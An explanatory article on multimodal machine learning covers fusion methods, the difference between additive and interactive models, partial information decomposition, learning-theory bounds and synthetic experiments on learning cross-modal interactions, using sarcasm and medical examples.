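# Multimodal learning: how combining data sources improves prediction and complicates explanation

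## What multimodal models combine, and what it means to explain them

Multimodal learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with models that use more than one kind of data, such as photographs with captions, speech with video, or microscope slides of a tumour with measurements of its gene activity. People usually build these models because they expect a second source of data to improve predictions, but the usual complaint is that it also makes the model harder to explain.

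A social-media post might pair the text "Perfect day for a picnic!" with a photograph of a flooded field. The text alone is cheerful and the photograph alone shows bad weather, so a reader needs both to tell that the post is sarcastic. Schifanella, de Juan and colleagues collected real posts like this from Instagram, Tumblr and Twitter for *Detecting Sarcasm in Multimodal Social Platforms* (2016). One reverses the contrast, pairing a complaint about "rubbish weather" in Liverpool with a picture of beautiful weather. They also noticed that greasy pizza was captioned "healthy" in sarcastic posts and "unhealthy" in sincere ones, so the pizza alone did not indicate sarcasm.

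Many sarcastic posts can be understood without their photographs. Schifanella and colleagues asked whether each post's text was enough to convey the sarcasm and whether the image helped. Sometimes a hashtag or an emoji had already made the sarcasm clear, and the picture only added another clue. In other posts the reader needed both text and image, as with a remark about "crowds of people" over a picture of an empty room.

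### Modalities, representations and fusion

A modality is one kind of input data. *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Liang, Zadeh and Morency, 2022) defines it more broadly as a way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon, and places modalities on a scale from raw (a microphone recording) to abstract (the language extracted from that recording). A multimodal model uses two or more modalities, while a unimodal model uses one.

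Modalities differ in structure. An image is a grid of pixels in which neighbouring pixels are related, a sentence is a sequence of words, and a gene profile is a list of numbers in no particular order. A network therefore usually begins by turning each input into a representation, a list of numbers that, if training has gone well, keeps the information the task requires. The part of the network that does this is called an encoder.

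Fusion is the step where a model combines its modalities. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021), in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, sort fusion methods by when this step happens. Early fusion joins the raw inputs, or simple features of them, before the main model processes them. Intermediate fusion, which they also call hybrid, gives each modality its own encoder and joins the learned representations. Late fusion uses a separate model to make a prediction from each modality, then combines the predictions with a rule such as an average, a maximum or a majority vote. For the picnic post, one model would make a prediction from the words alone and another from the flood alone, and a rule would combine the two predictions.

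### How a current vision-language model works

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text or a score for how well the two match. Qwen3-VL, a family of such models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a typical design. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes its three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector, here a small two-layer network, compresses every two-by-two block of these lists into one list, which is as long as the lists that represent pieces of words. A language model then receives the image pieces and word pieces, both called tokens, in one sequence. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, calls the image tokens "visual words".

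Training first adjusts only the projector, keeping the encoder and the language model fixed, and then adjusts all three together. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the image encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, to preserve both fine and coarse visual detail.

The language model combines modalities through attention. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. Image tokens usually come first in the sequence. A causal mask, part of the standard set-up in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), stops any token from drawing on later ones. So when the photograph comes first, information can pass from the image of the flood to the word "perfect", but not back.

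The weight from the word "perfect" to a patch of brown water depends on both the word and the patch, and it multiplies the patch's contribution. The same patch can therefore affect the answer differently under different captions. The architecture allows this but doesn't guarantee that a trained model will do it.

A few current models have no separate image encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that uses a single matrix multiplication to feed raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. The other sizes in the family keep a separate encoder. Encoders are still the dominant approach to image understanding, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

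The names for types of fusion mean different things in the older and newer literature. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses "late fusion" for a separately trained image encoder joined to a language model, although such a model never makes separate predictions. An and colleagues reserve "late" for more loosely connected systems built around a frozen language model and classify Qwen3-VL as "mid-fusion". All of these are intermediate fusion in the older scheme.

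### Separate evidence and interaction

The place of fusion matters less for explanation than the form of the score. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its score for two inputs a and b is a sum of one term per modality:

f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)

Here g can be any function of the text, however complicated, and h any function of the image. What the formula rules out is any influence of one on the other's term. Each photograph adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the caption. A model is interactive if no such sum reproduces its scores. (The score in question is the number the model computes before converting it to a probability. The conversion bends the scale, so a model that is additive in its scores is generally not additive in its probabilities.)

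An additive model can combine data sources that provide separate evidence. Suppose a slide shows rapidly dividing cells and the gene measurements show an overactive growth gene. The model might add two points of risk for the dividing cells and three for the gene, so a patient with both gets five. The gene data improve the prediction, perhaps a great deal, by adding information that the slide lacked, but the dividing cells add two points whatever the gene data show.

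Sarcasm about the weather is different, at least if it works in both directions, as the picnic and Liverpool posts suggest:

| | Sunny photograph | Grim photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful text | sincere | sarcastic |
| Gloomy text | sarcastic | sincere |

An additive model's scores for the two sarcastic posts add up to g(cheerful) + h(grim) + g(gloomy) + h(sunny). Its scores for the two sincere posts have the same total because they are made up of the same four numbers. No cut-off can therefore have both sarcastic posts above it and both sincere posts below it, however large the networks for g and h are.

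The fix is a third term that depends on both inputs together. The formula in *MultiViz* (2022), a paper on visualising multimodal models, has one part for each modality and a cross-modal part for the remainder. This remainder, called the cross-modal interaction, is the part of the score that no sum of one term per modality can reproduce. In the simplest case it is a product of the two inputs. If cheerful text and sunny photographs are coded as +1, and gloomy text and grim photographs as −1, then minus the product of the two codes is +1 for the sarcastic posts, where text and photograph disagree, and −1 for all others. Liang and colleagues note that statisticians call such an effect moderation, meaning that one variable changes how the other relates to the outcome.

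The argument depends on sarcasm occurring in both directions. If cheerful text over a grim photograph were the only sarcastic combination, an additive model could detect it by giving one point for cheerful words and one for a grim picture, then classifying any total above one and a half as sarcastic. A task can therefore require both modalities, because neither is enough to determine the answer alone, without requiring an interactive model.

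Examples that require both text and image can be mistaken for examples that require a model to capture an interaction between the two. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) introduced a dataset with "benign confounders", minimal changes to the image or text that make a hateful meme harmless. For example, "Love the way you smell today" is an insult beside a picture of a skunk but harmless beside a picture of roses, and the skunk picture is harmless with a plain remark about how skunks smell. A model that uses only the text or only the image can't classify all three memes correctly. But because only one of the three is hateful, a model that adds a score for the text to a score for the image can still separate it from the other two.

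The fusion method only partly determines whether a model is additive. Late fusion that averages scores is always additive. Taking a maximum or a majority vote is not strictly additive, but it also fails on the weather table because a higher score from one model can never lower the combined result. Early fusion allows interactions but does not guarantee them. Hessel and Lee's standard example of an additive model is a linear model trained on text and image features joined end to end.

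Liang and colleagues distinguish connections from interactions, which are often confused. A picture of a dog and the word "dog" are connected in the data even if no model ever sees them, but they interact only when a model processes them together for a task. Liang and colleagues use "interaction" more broadly than Hessel and Lee do, counting even additive combination as one form of it. Information theory divides what two sources offer more finely, into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, but the additive formula is enough to state the dispute.

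### The claim that multimodal models predict better and explain worse

Joshi and colleagues write that multimodal models have more predictive power than unimodal ones because they extract knowledge from several modalities, and that they also gain richer representations with features relevant to the task. But the interplay of heterogeneous, high-dimensional sources also "makes explainability a key concern for multimodal data", according to the same paper.

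Joshi and colleagues test neither half of the claim, since their review only surveys other people's work. For the first half, they cite one paper, a 2018 study by Park and colleagues, which they describe elsewhere in the review as pioneering work on generating multimodal explanations. That paper is an odd choice of evidence that a second source improves prediction in general. Their sentence about explainability has no citation.

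"Interplay" could also mean two things. The sources may differ in kind, so that an explanation has to set a region of a slide beside the activity of a gene, in units that can't be compared directly. Additive models have this problem too. Or the sources may interact in Hessel and Lee's sense, where the photograph has no fixed contribution because its effect depends on the caption. This second difficulty is more fundamental, for reasons that can be stated formally, but it arises only to the extent that models rely on interactions. If the gains come mostly from separate evidence, combining sources can improve prediction while mostly avoiding this second difficulty in explanation.

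### What can count as an explanation

The phrase "multimodal explanation" is also ambiguous. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023), a review that extends the one by Joshi and colleagues, includes methods that explain an image classifier in a written sentence, where the model uses one modality and the explanation uses another. Explaining a model that combines modalities is a separate problem, and the review lists explaining the fusion step among the field's open challenges.

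The word "explanation" is used for at least four different things. An attribution assigns each input feature, or each pair of features, a share of the output. For the picnic post, it might be a number for every word and a heat map over the photograph. Attributions are often computed as Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which features could be added. A written reason is a sentence the system produces alongside its answer, such as "sarcastic, because nobody picnics in a flood". The model of Park and colleagues combined such a sentence with a highlighted region of the image.

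An account of internal mechanism might trace which components inside the network carry information about the water to the word "perfect", and check how the answer changes when a researcher disables them. The remaining option is to build a model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. Additive models partly meet this standard. Printing g(a) and h(b) shows exactly how the score divides between text and image, but g may be a deep network that nobody can read.

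Both reviews distinguish introspection, which concerns the network's internal behaviour, from justification, which gives reasons in a form that people find natural. According to Joshi and colleagues, justifications are easy to follow but do not show what caused the output, while introspective accounts stay closer to the network but are hard to understand.

The underlying distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is more faithful the more accurately it reflects what the model computed; Joshi and colleagues describe faithful explanations as accurate to the model's internal decisions and processes. It is more plausible the more it sounds right to the reader. Suppose a model flags the picnic post only because exclamation marks were common in the sarcastic posts it trained on, and the photograph has no effect on its score. The sentence about picnics and floods would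 still give an excellent reason to call the post sarcastic, but it would not describe how the model reached its score. The model would flag the same caption over a photograph of a sunny meadow. Conversely, a heat map that singles out the exclamation mark would be faithful but seem implausible. A reader who has only the explanation cannot tell these cases apart, so judging faithfulness requires an independent check on the model.

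For prediction, theory and constructed tasks can show what a second source could contribute, and medical comparisons can show whether it helped in practice. Measurements on trained models can show how much of their performance depends on interaction between the sources, and removing the image can show whether a model used it at all. For explanation, trials on problems with known answers can show whether a method recovers an interaction. Inspecting a network's internals can show where the modalities are combined, and studies with people can show whether an explanation helps anyone judge the model better.

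## Theory: when a second data source can improve prediction

Information theory measures how much an ideal predictor could learn about the answer from a data source. Learning theory studies how much of that information a model can learn from a limited number of examples. Both give reasons to expect a second source to improve prediction, even if the sources don't interact.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

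Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A witness provides one bit if they always report the toss correctly and none if they guess.

The total I(X1,X2;Y) does not show what each of the two sources contributes. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two ways of sending a message by letter. The sender could encrypt the message and explain how to decrypt it in a second letter, so that each letter is useless alone, or could send the same plain letter twice, so that either one is enough. The reader learns the same message both ways.

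Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition (PID) to tell such cases apart. PID splits the total into redundant information R, which either source gives, unique information U1 and U2, which only one source gives, and synergistic information S, which appears only when the reader has both:

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

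I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the amount that X2 adds for someone who already has X1:

I(X2;Y|X1) = U2 + S

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) point out in *Quantifying unique information* that this identity holds in any two-source decomposition that obeys the three equations above. The gain from a second source can therefore consist entirely of unique information, with no synergy. For an ideal predictor the gain is never negative, because the predictor can always ignore X2. If the penalty for a prediction is −log2 of the probability given to the true answer, then U2 + S equals the drop in the lowest achievable average penalty when X2 is added.

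The three equations have four unknowns, so PID needs a separate definition of one of the parts. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking the smaller amount of information that either source gives about each possible answer, then averaging over the answers. Harder and colleagues soon found a flaw in this definition, as Liardi and colleagues recount. If two coins are tossed independently, each source is the result of one coin, and the answer is the pair of results, then the sources have no information in common. The definition still counts one bit as redundant, because both sources give the same amount of information about every answer. It then follows from the equations that the remaining bit counts as synergy.

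Bertschinger and colleagues define unique information in terms of decisions. X2 has unique information about Y if, for some choice whose payoffs depend on Y, a person who sees only X2 would do better than a person who sees only X1. Whether such a choice exists depends only on how each source separately relates to Y. They therefore consider every joint distribution that preserves those two relationships, and define U2 as the smallest value of I(X2;Y|X1) among them. Synergy is the amount by which the true total information that X1 and X2 together provide about Y exceeds the smallest total among these distributions. For the two coins, this correctly gives one unique bit each and no synergy.

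Not everyone accepts this definition. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID with no consensus on the best, and some of the properties that researchers want are provably incompatible. Some approaches allow negative parts, which their proponents interpret as misinformation. The sum U2 + S is the same under every definition that keeps the three equations, but definitions can divide it differently, so the share of a gain attributed to synergy depends partly on the definition chosen.

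The difficulties grow with three or more sources. Williams and Beer's scheme already has 18 parts for three sources. In *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues proved that the 2013 definition can't be extended to that scheme without making some parts negative.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) brought the 2013 definition into multimodal learning with two estimators. One solves the minimisation exactly when each source has up to about 100 distinct values, and the other uses neural networks to approximate it for images and other high-dimensional data. Both recovered the known values for simple logical functions. The paper also showed that the parts depend on how one describes the data. For points from two bell-shaped clouds, the estimates changed when distance and angle replaced horizontal and vertical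 position. PID is now common in the field, but *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 170 recent studies, still lists estimation in high dimensions as an open problem.

### Worked examples in bits

Suppose now that the weather posts include sarcasm in both directions and that all four combinations of text and photograph are equally common. Half of the cheerful texts are sarcastic and so are half of the gloomy ones, so the text alone provides zero bits of information about sarcasm. The same is true of the photograph. Together they determine whether a post is sarcastic, which provides one bit, all of it synergy. Logicians call this function exclusive or (XOR).

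The other extreme is two identical copies of the answer, such as two printouts of one conclusive test result. Each copy provides one bit, and the two together still provide one bit, because all of the information is redundant.

The most instructive case lies between these. Suppose a condition is present in half of all patients, and two sensors each detect it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. One sensor leaves the doctor with a 90-to-10 split, which is an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the sensor has provided 0.53. With two sensors there are two situations:

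- In 82% of cases the sensors agree (81% both right, 1% both wrong). They are then right 81 times out of 82, and only about 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain.
- In 18% of cases they disagree, and the full bit remains.

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.26 bits, so the pair provides 0.74 and the second sensor has added 0.21.

Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, all of this 0.21 is synergy. Both sensors relate to the condition in the same way, so neither has unique information. These two separate relationships would be the same if the second sensor were a copy of the first, in which case it would add nothing. The definition therefore counts whatever it does add as synergy.

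Yet the best way to combine the two sensors is to add their contributions to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the condition. A positive reading multiplies the odds by nine, which adds 2.2 to the log-odds, and a negative reading divides the odds by nine, which subtracts 2.2. The total is 4.4 if both readings are positive, 0 if they disagree and −4.4 if both are negative. Because this score is a sum, an explanation that lists the two contributions is complete.

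In this example, the second sensor doesn't improve accuracy. The doctor follows the sensors when they agree and can only guess when they disagree, so the share of correct answers is 81% plus half of 18%, or 90% as before. But the second sensor does show the doctor which cases are doubtful, which is useful if the doctor can order another test. With one sensor every diagnosis is 90% certain, while with two most are nearly 99% certain and the rest are 50% certain. This gain shows up in the AUC, a measure based on ranking, which rises from 0.90 to 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, counting ties as half. A third sensor of the same kind would break the ties and raise accuracy to 97%, again by simple addition.

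The example is more dramatic if cheerful text over a grim photograph is the only sarcastic combination and all four combinations are equally common. The text alone then provides 0.31 bits of information about whether a post is sarcastic, and the text and photograph together provide 0.81. The 0.5-bit gain is all synergy under the 2013 definition. Adding the photograph raises accuracy from 75%, which one could get by calling every post sincere, to 100%. But the simple points system from the previous section still classifies every post correctly.

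| Example | One source | Both sources | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic | Is an additive score enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in both directions (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Two copies of the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Two coins, answer is the pair | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Two sensors, each 90% reliable | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.21 | yes |
| Sarcasm in one direction (AND) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

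Synergy in the information-theoretic sense is a property of the data under a particular definition, whereas cross-modal interaction, or non-additivity, is a property of the score a model computes. Bertschinger and colleagues derive a condition that any distribution with zero synergy must meet. For a yes-or-no answer, if every combination of inputs and answer sometimes occurs, that condition implies that the best log-odds are additive. Data that require a non-additive score must therefore contain some synergy. The sensor example shows that the converse fails, because its data contain synergy even though the best score is additive, so measured synergy doesn't imply that a good model will be hard to explain.

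### Learning from a limited number of examples

Extra inputs never make an ideal predictor less accurate, but they can hurt a model that learns from examples by giving it more ways to fit coincidences in its training set. In *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2021) set out to prove when the benefit outweighs this risk.

Huang and colleagues assume that the true relationship between the modalities and the answer has two stages. A function g* turns all the modalities into a latent representation, an intermediate list of numbers, and a function h* turns that representation into the answer. The model learns its own versions, ĝ and ĥ, by minimising its average loss on m training examples. They compare a model that receives a set M of modalities with one that receives a smaller subset N, using the population risk r, the expected loss on new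 cases.

Their central quantity is what they call latent representation quality:

η(g) = the lowest r(h∘g) that any available h can achieve − r(h*∘g*)

Here h∘g means applying g and then h. To find η, we hold the learned representation fixed, add the best possible final stage, and measure how much worse the result is than the true function. Despite the name, a lower η is better and zero is perfect.

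Theorem 1 states that, with high probability,

risk with M − risk with N ≤ η(ĝ_M) − η(ĝ_N) + a complexity term + terms of order 1/√m

The complexity term is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random labels. For common classes, it also shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so with enough examples the bound depends mainly on which set of modalities has produced the better representation.

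Theorem 2 puts an upper limit on η itself. The limit is the model's training loss, measured relative to the loss of the true functions, plus complexity terms and another term of order 1/√m. Adding a modality can only lower the training loss, but it raises the complexity. Huang and colleagues turn this trade-off into a rule: use the larger set if

L_N − L_M ≥ √(C_M/m) − √(C_N/m)

where L is the training loss and C the complexity of the class of models. The right-hand side shrinks as the sample grows, so a hundred times more data makes the price of an extra modality ten times smaller.

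The theorems assume that the loss is smooth and bounded, and that the true functions g* and h* are among those the model could learn, a condition called realizability. They also assume that the classes are nested, meaning that a model with more modalities can compute anything that a model with fewer can, by ignoring the extra ones. Nesting is reasonable for most networks, but realizability is a stronger assumption, and nobody can check it for a real dataset.

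Even with these assumptions, the argument proves less than the paper's title suggests. The rule compares two upper limits on risk, and the model with the lower limit can still have the higher risk. Huang and colleagues write only that η "may be" lower with more modalities, and they leave the general proof open in a footnote. They do prove it in one special case, where both stages are linear and the latent representation is as large as the input.

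That special case is the only setting in which Huang and colleagues prove that an extra modality never makes the representation worse. It rules out cross-modal interaction, because a linear function of joined modalities is additive, like Hessel and Lee's standard example. Huang and colleagues' general theorems hold whether the true function is additive or interactive, so they don't distinguish between the two.

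Their simulation is also additive. They generated four vectors of 100 random numbers each and defined the answer as the sum of all 400 numbers. When the vectors were independent, the model's mean squared error was about 302 with one vector, 207 with two, 103 with three and zero with all four. These errors are close to the total variance of the numbers the model had not received, which was 300, 200, 100 and 0. When the four vectors were identical, the error was zero with only one, because the others added no new information about the sum.

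Huang and colleagues also trained models to recognise six emotions in recordings of acted conversations. With all 13,200 training examples, accuracy was 49.9% for text alone, 51.1% or 53.0% for text with one other modality, depending on the modality, and 53.9% for text, video and audio together. With a thousandth of the data, the three modalities together reached 32.2%, below both two-modality combinations (34.3% and 38.4%). The trade-off would produce this pattern, although the two-modality scores varied by three to five points. Huang and colleagues say the three-modality model does worse than a single modality on small samples, but in their table it beats text alone at every sample size.

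### A second source that helps only during training

Lu (2023), in *A Theory of Multimodal Learning*, objects that Huang and colleagues do not estimate how large the advantage of multimodal learning can be. They also compare models of the same kind, so a single-modality model of another kind might do as well. Lu set out to explain why a model trained on several modalities can beat a specialised model even when tested on only one.

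In Lu's main example, the first modality is a number a between 0 and 1, the second is b = θa for some unknown θ, and the answer is sin(1/b). A learner who knows this general form can compute θ = b/a from a single pair (a, b), which solves the problem.

A learner that sees only a and the answers has to find θ by fitting sin(1/(θa)) to those answers. When θ is tiny, this function oscillates so fast that some value of θ will fit almost any set of answers, including random ones, so a good fit to the training data is poor evidence that θ is right. Lu compares the two learning problems by their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. It is one for the functions θa and infinite for the functions sin(1/(θa)).

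Lu also computes a Gaussian average for each class, which measures how closely its functions can fit random noise over n examples. This average is at most of order √n for the rule that links a to b, but can be of order n for the sine family. Since the error bounds divide the average by n, the first bound falls as 1/√n while the second doesn't fall. The ratio of the two bounds gives Lu's main result, an improvement of up to order √n. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

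A learner that knows θ can calculate b from a, so in PID terms b adds zero bits and U2 + S = 0. Having b helps only by making the rule easier to find. There is also no interaction between a and b, because the answer depends on b alone.

The general theory requires two conditions, connection and heterogeneity. Connection means that a model can learn to map one modality to the other. Heterogeneity means that learning from both modalities is easier than learning from one. Two identical modalities are perfectly connected but have no heterogeneity, so the second modality adds nothing. If the first modality is pure noise, heterogeneity is large but there is no connection between the two.

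Lu's learning procedure uses many unlabelled pairs to learn a function that predicts b from a, and a smaller set of labelled examples to learn to predict the answer from both. At test time b is missing, so the procedure substitutes its own prediction of b. Lu proves that the resulting risk approaches that of the best predictor with access to the real b, except for the error of the best available mapping from a to b, which more data cannot remove.

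A counterexample shows why that term is needed. If a and b are independent coin tosses and the answer depends only on b, no function of a can recover b, so predictions from a are no better than chance. Similarly, if a hospital trained a model on slides and gene measurements but then used it on slides alone, the gene measurements could help only as far as the slides predict them.

Lu addresses the objection about other kinds of model with a second theorem. Lu constructs a family of problems on which every class of single-modality models has at least a constant error, whatever the sample size, while the two-part procedure has no excess error. The theorem doesn't show that such problems are common, and Lu concedes that the sine example is "somewhat artificial". The main theorem requires that the predictor's output change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. The sine example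 violates this condition because sin(1/b) changes arbitrarily fast near zero.

### Later bounds and what they leave out

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend these arguments to new settings. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) studies models that learn from both labelled and unlabelled data, and expresses the benefit of the unlabelled examples as a separate term that lowers the error bound. *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) studies in-context learning, where a model learns a task from worked examples in its prompt. The advantage of adding images to text in this setting depends on I(V;Y|T), the information that the image V gives about the answer Y once the text T is known. This quantity is again U2 + S, so the bound applies equally to separate evidence and to synergy. The prompt also needs enough examples to offset the greater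 complexity of the combined input.

Zhou, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Quantifying Multimodal Capabilities*, extend Huang and colleagues' analysis to metric learning, in which a model learns how similar two cases are. They keep the assumptions of realizability and nested classes. Their most distinctive result is meant to guarantee a minimum benefit from extra modalities, but it concerns the loss on the training data, which any larger class of models can reduce. The inequality is also hard to accept as printed, because if its right-hand side is positive, as they say, the model with more modalities has the higher training loss. This contradicts an earlier proposition in the paper.

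Mohsin and Abdulrashid (2025), in *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging*, call I(Y;T|X) a "synergy term", where X is an image and T the patient's clinical data. The name is misleading because the quantity also includes unique information. The model they analyse is additive. They also argue that combining modalities reduces the number of examples needed, because the capacity of the combined class is at most the sum of the two separate capacities. But the combined class contains each separate class (with the other term set to zero), so its capacity is at least as large as either. An upper limit equal to the sum therefore can't show that fewer examples are needed.

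Their experiment is more informative than the proof. They made synthetic images with or without a bright lesion, paired them with three clinical values, and trained on small samples:

| Training examples per class | Image only | Clinical data only | Both, additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.4% | 45.6% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 45.6% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 88.3% | 45.6% | 89.4% |
| 40 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 89.4% |

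With five examples per class, the additive model gained 16 percentage points over the image alone, without any interaction in its score, but with 40 it did slightly worse than the image alone. Huang and colleagues' rule would suggest the opposite, since more data should make a second modality easier to use. However, the reversal is weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 180 cases, which would mean the reversal amounts to five cases. The clinical-data model also scored an identical 45.6%, below chance, at three sample sizes, which suggests that it learned nothing until the last sample size.

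Noise is one reason real results can depart from the bounds. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) criticises earlier theory for omitting nuisance features (patterns in the data that are irrelevant to the answer) and noise specific to one modality. For training on paired data, it compares aligning the two modalities' representations with predicting one modality from the other. Which works better depends on the structure of the noise, and multimodal training can also do harm.

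These frameworks cover only some patterns of missing data. Huang and colleagues' framework covers a modality that nobody collected, and Lu's covers one that is available in training but absent from every test case. Neither models the pattern more likely in a hospital, where gene measurements are missing for some patients and present for others, often for reasons related to how ill the patients are.

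The theory's largest omission is optimization, the process by which training searches for a good model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that extra modalities sometimes make networks worse in practice, and that other researchers attribute this to how modalities affect one another during training. Their theorems assume that training has already found the model with the lowest loss. That assumption is most doubtful for tasks like two-way sarcasm, where neither source alone provides any information about the answer to guide training.

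## Experiments on constructed tasks: whether networks learn interactions

Natural data make it hard to test whether training finds the best available model. If adding photographs doesn't improve a sarcasm detector, the network may have missed the interaction between text and image, or the posts may have contained none. Researchers therefore build artificial tasks in which they choose which inputs, alone or in combination, determine the answer, so a failure must come from the network or its training. Such tasks can't show how often natural data contain interactions, or whether natural interactions are as hard to learn as artificial ones.

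### An early comparison of fusion models

In their 2023 paper on PID, Liang and colleagues generated data from three lists of random numbers. One list went into the first modality only, one into the second only, and one into both. They computed the answer from the shared list (a redundancy task), from one private list (a uniqueness task) or from both private lists (a synergy task). They then trained ten kinds of fusion model on each task. Because the answers contained random noise, even the best models reached only about 75% accuracy.

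| Model | Redundancy task | Uniqueness task | Synergy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 74% | 55% | 66% |
| Early fusion | 71% | 66% | 56% |
| Multimodal transformer | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Tensor fusion | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Average of all ten | 73% | 68% | 68% |

Liang and colleagues concluded that synergy is the hardest kind of information to capture. On average, the models' predictions contained 0.21 bits of synergy, compared with 0.41 bits of redundant and 0.37 bits of unique information. Accuracy supports this conclusion less clearly, since it averaged 68% on both the uniqueness and the synergy task.

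The synergy task also tested interaction only loosely. Its answer is computed from two private lists, so it requires both modalities, but a sum of two terms may still predict it fairly well. The additive model reached 66%, only eight points below tensor fusion, which multiplies every feature of one modality by every feature of the other. A model's ability to represent a solution is evidently a poor guide to whether training will find it. Early fusion allows interactions, yet it did worse than the additive model. On the uniqueness task, the additive model scored 55%, although it could have succeeded by setting one of its terms to zero.

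### An interaction hidden behind 94% accuracy

XOR is a stricter test because neither modality alone provides any information about the answer. *SynIB* (Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues, 2026) mixed XOR examples with easier ones. Each example consisted of two lists of 32 numbers, one per modality. In 45% of examples only the first modality contained the answer, and in another 45% both did. The remaining 10% were the XOR examples, in which each modality contained one bit and the answer was whether the two bits differed. Everything else was noise.

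After ordinary training on 1,800 examples, the network was right on 94.4% of test cases. On the XOR cases it was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, which implies about 99% accuracy on the other cases. Judged only by its overall score, the network would have looked like a successful multimodal model.

Kontras and colleagues found no sign of interference, a common explanation in which the easy examples push the network's weights in directions that undo what it learns from the hard ones. They computed the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights, separately for each kind of example. They then measured how strongly each kind pushed the weights relative to the size of its errors, and whether different kinds pushed in the same direction. The XOR examples pushed hardest, in a direction almost unrelated to the others. The network had memorised about 180 XOR cases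 without learning the rule, since its loss fell to zero on the XOR training examples but rose on held-out ones.

The evidence for memorisation is stronger than the evidence against interference. Kontras and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours unrelated gradients, because each kind of information occupies its own block of numbers and only one block is active at a time. A scarcity of XOR examples does not fully explain the memorisation, because overall accuracy fell sharply as the researchers changed the mixture so that XOR examples dominated.

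### Penalising confidence when a modality is masked

SynIB, the training method that Kontras and colleagues propose, starts from the definition of synergy. If an answer depends on an interaction, a model should become unsure when one modality loses its information. The method therefore runs each example again with part of one modality replaced by noise, and minimises

error on the full input + λ × confidence on the masked input

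Confidence here is the distance between the model's prediction and a fixed reference, usually an even split between the possible answers. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The result depends on which features are masked. One version of the method masks them at random. Another trains a small network to find the smallest set of features that a single-modality predictor needs, then keeps those and corrupts the rest. Any confidence the model still has after this corruption must come from single-modality cues.

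On the mixture task, the learned mask raised accuracy on XOR cases from 50.1% to 88.6% and overall accuracy to 98.3%. Random masking reached about 87% on the XOR cases, and a mask that used the true position of the XOR features reached 91%. Adding masked copies with their correct answers to the training data helped little, so the penalty itself seems to matter. Under SynIB, the XOR examples affected the weights least of the three kinds, and training and held-out losses stayed close, as expected if the method reduces memorisation.

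Kontras and colleagues derive the penalty from a lower bound on I(X1;Y|X2). In PID terms, I(X1;Y|X2) equals U1 + S, the unique information in X1 plus synergy, so the penalty isn't specific to synergy. The learned mask is an attempt to separate synergy from unique information.

In a second task, every example was an XOR problem, but the first modality also contained a shortcut, a feature that tracked the answer during training but not at test time. With 300 training examples, ordinary training fell to chance accuracy once the shortcut's strength passed 0.6 (1 is perfectly reliable). At strength 1, SynIB reached 83% accuracy with the learned mask and 68% with random masking. The ordinary runs used a learning rate about 30 times higher, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

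### From XOR to real posts and videos

Nobody knows which real examples contain an interaction, so as a substitute Kontras and colleagues used the test items that every unimodal model got wrong. They did this for hateful memes, sarcasm (MUStARD), humour (UR-Funny) and sentiment (MOSI). In the table, "best rival" is the highest score among the other methods they tried, and the SynIB score is from its better version in each column.

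| Dataset | Share of items all unimodal models missed | Those items: ordinary fusion | Those items: best rival | Those items: SynIB | All items: best rival | All items: SynIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 26.5% | 33.8% | 45.9% | 48.9% | 68.7% | 69.8% |
| MUStARD | 12.7% | 25.4% | 45.1% | 52.9% | 60.3% | 64.1% |
| UR-Funny | 11.6% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 22.8% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| MOSI | 2.5% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 37.2% | 74.7% | 75.3% |

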